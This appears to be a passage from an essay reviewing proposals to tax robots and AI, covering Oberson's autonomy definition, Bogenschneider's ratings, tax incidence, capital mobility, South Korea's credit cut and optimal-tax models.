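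Self-reporting also works less well when an honest answer raises the firm's tax. Bogenschneider himself says that the American "check-the-box" rules, which simplified the classification of legal entities, laid the foundation for widespread corporate tax avoidance. A firm that could lower its tax by describing a robot as an ordinary machine would be similarly tempted. If the law limited a deduction, the firm would at least have to prove that it qualified, whereas officials would have to find the robots themselves to impose a new charge on them.

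### Oberson's alternative

Xavier Oberson believes legislators can define what they want to tax if they ignore its physical form. In *Taxing Robots?* (2017), he defined robots by their use of artificial intelligence and a sufficient level of autonomy. *How taxing robots could help bridge future revenue gaps* (2017), an article for the OECD's yearbook, called for a "form neutral" definition that covers robots, bots and similar machines and focuses on their effect on human work. In *Taxing artificial intelligence*, a December 2024 commentary for the Swiss website CDBF, he moved from robots to AI in general. He defined autonomy as an AI's ability to process, plan and act on its own, and considered it irrelevant whether the AI is in a network, a program or an industrial robot.

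Oberson's definition produces sensible results for the rented agent, the dishwasher and the spreadsheet. It probably leaves out the kiosk and the programmed welding arm, both of which can cost people their jobs. Autonomy is also a matter of degree. Nevada was able to borrow a scale that engineers had written for driving, but a general tax would also need one for clerical, legal and medical work. Oberson leaves the exact wording to the legislator.

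He would proceed in two stages, first taxing firms that use AI in place of people. His leading option is an income tax on the imputed salary, which could also be subject to social security contributions. His descriptions of that salary suggest two different tax bases, the full human wage and, in the yearbook article, the economic advantage of using the robot over a human workforce. If a robot that costs $30,000 a year takes over a $40,000 job, the first base is $40,000 and the second is $10,000. At the US payroll tax rate of 15.3 per cent, the firm would owe $6,120 on the first base or $1,530 on the second.

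Either base requires officials to find a human equivalent. This is easy enough for a robot that takes over one bartender's shift, but much harder for an agent that drafts a thousand letters overnight, because no firm would have paid people to write them all. Oberson compares the imputed salary to a Swiss tax on the rent that homeowners save by living in their own homes. Kovacev finds the comparison discouraging, citing research that the Swiss tax loses revenue overall because owners take out large mortgages, inflate their expenses and undervalue the rent.

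Oberson offers simpler alternatives. A flat-rate tax would approximate the value robots create, and a usage tax would apply to particular automated machines, usually in shops or factories. An object tax would fall on ownership, as taxes on cars and dogs do. He wrote in 2017 that it did not suit modern job-replacing robots, but he included it as an option in 2024. Governments could also charge value-added tax on a robot's services, at first on the same terms as comparable human work. Kovacev objected that treating a robot as a separate taxable person for this purpose would mean dividing the value a firm adds between the robot and everyone else.

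In the second stage, the AI would become the taxpayer. Oberson sets four conditions for this: autonomy, assets of its own, a means of identification and human control. He cites companies as a precedent, since legislators first recognised them as legal persons and then taxed their profits. Kovacev doubts that this would change much, because the money would still come from the people who own or control the machine. Tax might be easier to collect from an AI that held its own assets, but someone would have to give it those assets.

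Oberson does not try to refute the 2018 article. His yearbook article lists the 2018 article's working paper version among its references and describes tax neutrality as a recent suggestion, without endorsing or rejecting it. The "automation tax" he describes there, which rises with a firm's sales per employee, is closer to Meisel's proposal than to the levy on layoffs. His book *Taxing Robots* (2019) has sections on automation taxes, limits on deductions and a higher corporate rate, the last under the heading of changing the tax system. His main disagreement with Abbott and Bogenschneider is over treating the robot as a taxpayer, which he considers a likely development but their proposals do not require.

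### How the authors refined their position

In his 2020 article, Bogenschneider rated eleven methods of taxing robots, including the original five and the imputed salary. He asked whether each is neutral between workers and robots, how easily firms could avoid it, how much revenue it would raise, and whether it leaves firms an incentive to invest. By incentive he meant mainly that firms can still deduct what they spend on robots.

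| Method | Neutral | Avoidability | Incentives | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting deductions | No | Moderate | Poor | Moderate |
| Automation tax | Yes | Low | Poor | Moderate |
| Tax preferences for workers | Yes | Not applicable | Excellent | Negative |
| Corporate self-employment tax | Yes | Low | Poor | High |
| Higher corporate rate | No | High | Excellent | Moderate |
| Imputed salary | Yes | Low | Moderate | High |

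Bogenschneider called the ratings preliminary and not a substitute for an empirical study. In them, he no longer counted limits on deductions as neutral, although the 2018 article had proposed them as part of achieving neutrality. Oberson's imputed salary rates as well as or better than three of the original five proposals on every criterion, so by Bogenschneider's own scoring it is a better design than those three. The other two are tax preferences for workers and a higher corporate tax rate, neither of which requires defining a robot.

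The table has no column for how hard each tax is to administer, which makes some of the taxes look better than they should. It rates the automation tax as hard to avoid, which is difficult to reconcile with Bart's Taproom, a business that avoids the tax by never hiring. It gives the imputed salary the same rating, which is right only if firms would not understate that salary as Swiss homeowners understate their imputed rent.

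Abbott returned to the subject the same year in *The Reasonable Robot*. Lowering taxes on wages and raising them on profits would move the tax system towards his principle of equal treatment for AI and people, without requiring a legal definition of AI.

### The Sanders proposal

The argument came up again in 2025, when US senator Bernie Sanders proposed taxing corporations that use AI and giving the revenue to displaced workers. According to *Robert Kovacev Discusses AI Tax Proposal in Tax Notes*, a summary by his law firm, Miller & Chevalier, Kovacev called the worry about unemployment reasonable but thought the tax would be extremely difficult to write and enforce. He said it might cover cash machines or even Microsoft Word, since each does something a person once did: "what is the robot that you're targeting? You need to define it".

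Oberson's autonomy test would exclude the cash machine. Word is harder to classify than it used to be because Microsoft now sells it with a built-in AI assistant. Congress could copy Nevada and tax the price of the service, which would cover rented AI regardless of who owned the servers. But a Nevada fare pays for one ride in one kind of vehicle, whereas a software subscription can include a word processor, storage and an AI agent at one price. Officials would have to decide how much of that price to tax, and the seller would have an incentive to assign as little of it as possible to the agent.

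## Who would pay, and would productivity and investment suffer?

Robert Atkinson, the president of ITIF, argued that even a well-drafted robot tax would make a country poorer, because buying new machines is one of the main ways that firms take up new technology. When Atkinson (2019) published *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, US output per hour had grown by only 1.2 per cent a year since 2008, half the earlier rate, and a large generation was about to retire. He cited a study of 17 countries by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1993 and 2007. Steam power added about as much in Britain between 1850 and 1910. Graetz and Michaels also found that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on total hours worked.

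### Productivity

Atkinson expects competition to force firms to pass on much of what they save through automation, as lower prices or higher pay. People spend that money, which creates jobs elsewhere. If unemployment rises anyway, the central bank cuts interest rates until demand recovers.

Atkinson also rejects neutrality as a goal. He cites studies finding that a firm that buys new equipment captures only about half of the benefit to society. Its staff learn to use the machine and take that knowledge to their next employer, and its business partners gain when it adopts better communications technology. Firms therefore buy too little equipment when the tax system treats all spending alike, so Atkinson wanted Congress to add a tax credit on top of expensing. If he is right, a tax system that favours machines corrects a market failure, and Abbott and Bogenschneider's neutral system would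 make that failure worse.

Bogenschneider replied that investment by multinationals can also crowd out small rivals, as when Starbucks displaced local coffee shops in Europe. But he attributes Starbucks's tax advantage to profit shifting, which has little to do with machines. A better reply is that Atkinson's evidence covers equipment and information technology in general, not just machines that replace workers. When a shop replaces a cashier with a kiosk that costs almost as much, other firms probably learn very little from it, and the shop does not bear the cost of the cashier's lost earnings.

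Atkinson's other evidence partly supports Abbott and Bogenschneider. He says few firms spend more on robots than they save in labour costs, but firms make that comparison after tax. In Abbott and Bogenschneider's example, a robot that costs $5,000 more than a worker before tax costs $5,000 less after tax. Atkinson also cites research showing that extra first-year depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4 per cent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 per cent between 2008 and 2010. If tax breaks change how much equipment firms buy, some of that equipment may do work that people would have done more cheaply.

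Removing a tax break that has this effect would raise productivity, and this is Bogenschneider's main answer to the objection. He treats over-investment in robots as plausible but does not measure it. His answer also applies only to measures that go no further than taxing robots and workers equally. Gates wanted to go further and slow automation, and Kovacev points out that a tax with this aim treats robots like pollution. It would be a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it does to others. Kovacev doubts that automation does harm on balance, since new technology has generally raised employment and living standards in the long run.

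In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) describe a harm that could justify going further. When a worker loses her job, she spends less and many firms lose sales, but only her former employer gets the saving. Suppose automating a task saves a firm s and removes ℓ of demand, spread evenly across N firms, and further automation gets more expensive at a rate k. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, although the firms would earn more together at (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task closes the gap. If there are ten firms and automating a task removes $10,000 of demand, the firm that automates it loses only $1,000 of that, so the tax is $9,000.

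This result holds only if the lost demand does not return. If the central bank restores spending, as Atkinson expects, ℓ and the tax are both close to zero. The government would also have to observe how much each firm automates, a difficulty that also affects Abbott and Bogenschneider's automation tax.

Ryan Avent shared Atkinson's optimism when he debated Abbott in 2019. According to Somers, Avent pointed to record employment in Japan, Germany and South Korea, which all use many robots. He and Abbott both wanted to shift tax from labour to capital, so they mainly disagreed about whether to single out automation.

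### Who bears the tax

A robot has no money, so people pay any tax on it. Kovacev considers whether the robot's manufacturer, the firm that buys it or the firm's customers would pay. A sales tax on what robots produce clearly falls on customers, and he expected Geneva's charge on automated cashiers to raise shop prices. A fixed charge per robot would be hardest on small firms, because a family business would owe as much for each machine as a Fortune 500 company.

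Joachim Englisch, a German tax law professor whom Bogenschneider quotes, attacked the neutrality argument by looking at who bears each tax. Workers probably bear much of the payroll tax through lower pay, but a firm cannot recover a tax on a robot by paying the robot less. Taxing both at the same rate would therefore not be neutral. Payroll tax on a $40,000 job is $6,120. If the worker bears three-quarters of it, the tax adds only $1,530 to the firm's cost of employing her. The same $6,120 charged on a robot's imputed salary would all add to the robot's cost, unless its maker cut the price. A neutral charge on the robot would be $1,530, so the imputed salary tax is not neutral at the full payroll rate, although Bogenschneider rated it as neutral.

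A tax on profits may also lower wages. Economists often explain this with Arnold Harberger's *small open economy model*. In this model, the country is too small to affect the worldwide return on investment, and capital can cross its border but workers cannot. If the government taxes machines, investors move their money abroad until the remaining machines earn the world return after tax. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less.

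Suppose such a country produces $100 of output, with 60 per cent always going to workers and 40 per cent to owners of capital. A tax that adds 10 per cent to the cost of using capital drives out about 15 per cent of the capital. Workers lose $3.69 in wages and the government collects $3.41. Investors lose nothing, since they earn as much abroad. Workers would lose less if the government raised the $3.41 by taxing their wages directly. If capital could not leave, its owners would bear the whole tax and wages would not change.

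Bogenschneider objects that economists apply this model to countries it does not fit. The United States is a large economy, and Harberger offered no model of a large open one. He also argues that taxing labour makes little sense where workers are already scarce, as in Japan or Switzerland, and that an installed robot may be harder to move than a person. His strongest point is the one about size. A tax in a country as large as the United States would push enough capital abroad to lower returns everywhere, so investors would share the cost. The point about installed robots holds only until they wear out, because the firm can put the replacements in another country.

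The evidence suggests that workers bear part of the corporate tax burden, but not all of it. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch studied changes in German municipal business taxes and found that workers bore about half the burden. Kovacev cites their work when he calls corporate tax incidence highly controversial. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Owen Zidar estimated that workers bear 30 to 35 per cent of US state corporate taxes, landowners 25 to 30 per cent and firm owners about 40 per cent. Capital moves more easily between neighbouring towns or states than between countries, so workers may bear less of a national tax. Abbott and Bogenschneider's higher corporate rate would therefore shift some of the burden from labour to capital, but workers would probably still pay a substantial part of the increase.

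### Would robots move abroad?

Kovacev expects companies to move their robots across the bay if San Francisco taxes them, and to Mexico or China if the US does. He notes that the Italian bill would not have applied to foreign competitors, so Italians could still have lost their jobs to foreign firms instead of domestic robots. De la Feria and Grau Ruiz (2022), in *Taxing Robots*, add that output already tends to shift towards firms that spend a small share of their income on labour. They think a country that was alone in taxing robots would probably make its companies less competitive.

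Bogenschneider claims that investment flows towards high-tax countries "in nearly all cases", because a deduction saves more where the rate is higher. He argues that a profitable firm has a tax reason to build an automated factory in South Korea but not in Panama, where he values the deduction at zero. As evidence, he notes that London, New York and Frankfurt grow while Caribbean tax havens often stagnate. But those cities also have customers, suppliers and skilled workers, and his comparison does not separate their effect from that of tax.

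Suppose a firm with other taxable profits buys a $100 machine that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless.

| | Firm's outlay after tax relief | Tax a year later | Firm keeps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | $0 | $110 | 10% |
| 30% tax with expensing | $70 | $33 | $77 | 10% |
| The same, with half the receipts shifted to a zero-tax country | $70 | $16.50 | $93.50 | 34% |
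| 30% tax, deduction delayed by a year | $100 | $3 | $107 | 7% |

With expensing, the government in effect pays 30 per cent of the cost and takes 30 per cent of the receipts, so the firm earns the same 10 per cent as it would without tax. The high rate neither attracts nor deters the investment. It attracts investment only if the firm takes the deduction in the high-tax country and reports some of the income elsewhere. Bogenschneider assumes this in a footnote, writing that transfer pricing will shift the income out of South Korea anyway. In that case the government subsidises the robot, because it gives up $30 and gets back $16.50.

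The last row of the table shows that Abbott and Bogenschneider's proposals conflict. Limiting deductions for automated equipment would remove what keeps a high tax rate from deterring investment. A country that both raised its rate and delayed the deduction would give firms a reason to buy their machines elsewhere.

Expensing does not protect every investment either. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish the normal return, which investors need to make a project worthwhile, from rents, which are profits above it. A tax with full expensing and no deduction for interest falls only on rents, so in principle it does not discourage investment. But rents matter to a company choosing between countries. Suppose its patented product turns $100 into $150, and the normal return is $10. The company earns $40 in rents without tax and keeps $28 of that at a 30 per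 cent rate. If it can build its factory in either of two countries, it will prefer the one with the lower rate.

Attracting robots also does not guarantee revenue. In a version of Bastani and colleagues' model where foreign investors supply all the extra machinery, automation worsens European budgets even when governments hold public services at their present level. The income that goes abroad escapes consumption tax, and also capital tax if governments tax investors where they live.

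### South Korea

South Korea is the usual example of a country that has already tried a robot tax. In 2017 it had 710 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, the highest density in the world. It gave firms a tax credit for automation equipment, worth 3 per cent of the investment for large companies and 7 per cent for small and medium ones. President Moon Jae-in's government announced a cut that year, and the new law lowered the credit by two percentage points. A large company that bought $1 million of eligible machinery received a credit of $10,000 instead of $30,000.

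Bogenschneider calls South Korea's policy change a robot tax, while Kovacev says the press was wrong to call it one because the government had only reduced a subsidy. The cut counts as a robot tax under the broad definition, since press reports described its purpose as slowing automation. But it is weak evidence of how firms would respond to a new charge, because South Korea still subsidized automation.

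Kovacev reports that installations of industrial robots fell in 2017, for the first time since 2012, and calls it unclear whether the cut in the tax credit was the cause. The timing makes this unlikely, because the National Assembly did not pass the law until early 2018, and firms that expected a smaller credit had reason to buy machines sooner. In 2019, as growth slowed, the government announced plans to raise the credit again. Atkinson thought the original cut bordered on folly in a country with weak productivity and an ageing workforce.

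*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a research paper that shares its title with Oberson's commentary, is more favourable. It cites an empirical study suggesting that the Korean policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. The finding does not show whether the cut slowed productivity or drove investment abroad.

### What the formal models recommend

Economists have also calculated the best robot tax in models of the whole economy. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, assume that automation keeps getting cheaper and that robots compete with workers in routine jobs. Taxing robots raises those workers' wages, which gives the government another way to reduce inequality. In an early version of the paper, the tax is worthwhile only while people still do some of the routine work. Once robots do all of it, there are no routine wages left to protect, and the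 tax only makes production less efficient.

In their 2020 revision, people can choose their skills, and the best policy is to tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. The rate falls to zero after they retire, because younger people chose their occupations knowing that automation was coming.

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derive a formula for the best tax rate on robots, using evidence on how robots change wages at different income levels. They assume that the government can also use a progressive income tax but cannot tax people according to how much robots affect them. For the United States, the formula gives a rate between 1 and 3.7 per cent. The best rate can fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising. Acemoglu and colleagues' figure of 10.15 per cent is higher partly because they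 assume that Congress cannot correct the general tax rates on labour and capital.

Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, found that the best policy in the main version of their US model was no robot tax and a small tax on capital income. They compare economies that have finished adjusting to automation, so their result is compatible with a temporary robot tax that protects workers while the economy adjusts.

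Guerreiro and colleagues' tax disappears as automation advances, but Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, conclude that a tax should begin only when AI has become highly capable. In their model, which separates cognitive from manual work, the government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. This may happen once AI can replace people across enough cognitive tasks.

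Korinek and Lockwood also make the choice of tax depend on how far automation has advanced. They prefer to tax consumption while people still consume most of what the economy produces, and this tax could include robot services sold to households. They oppose taxing robots that businesses use, because this would distort investment. Their analysis covers only taxes meant to raise revenue, not those meant to change behaviour, so it does not rule out a tax designed to correct a bias towards automation.

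Korinek and Lockwood's advice changes if autonomous AI systems come to produce most economic value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. Taxing human consumption would then miss much of the economy, and governments would have to tax the systems' capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting, because whatever people take now cannot grow further. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 per cent.
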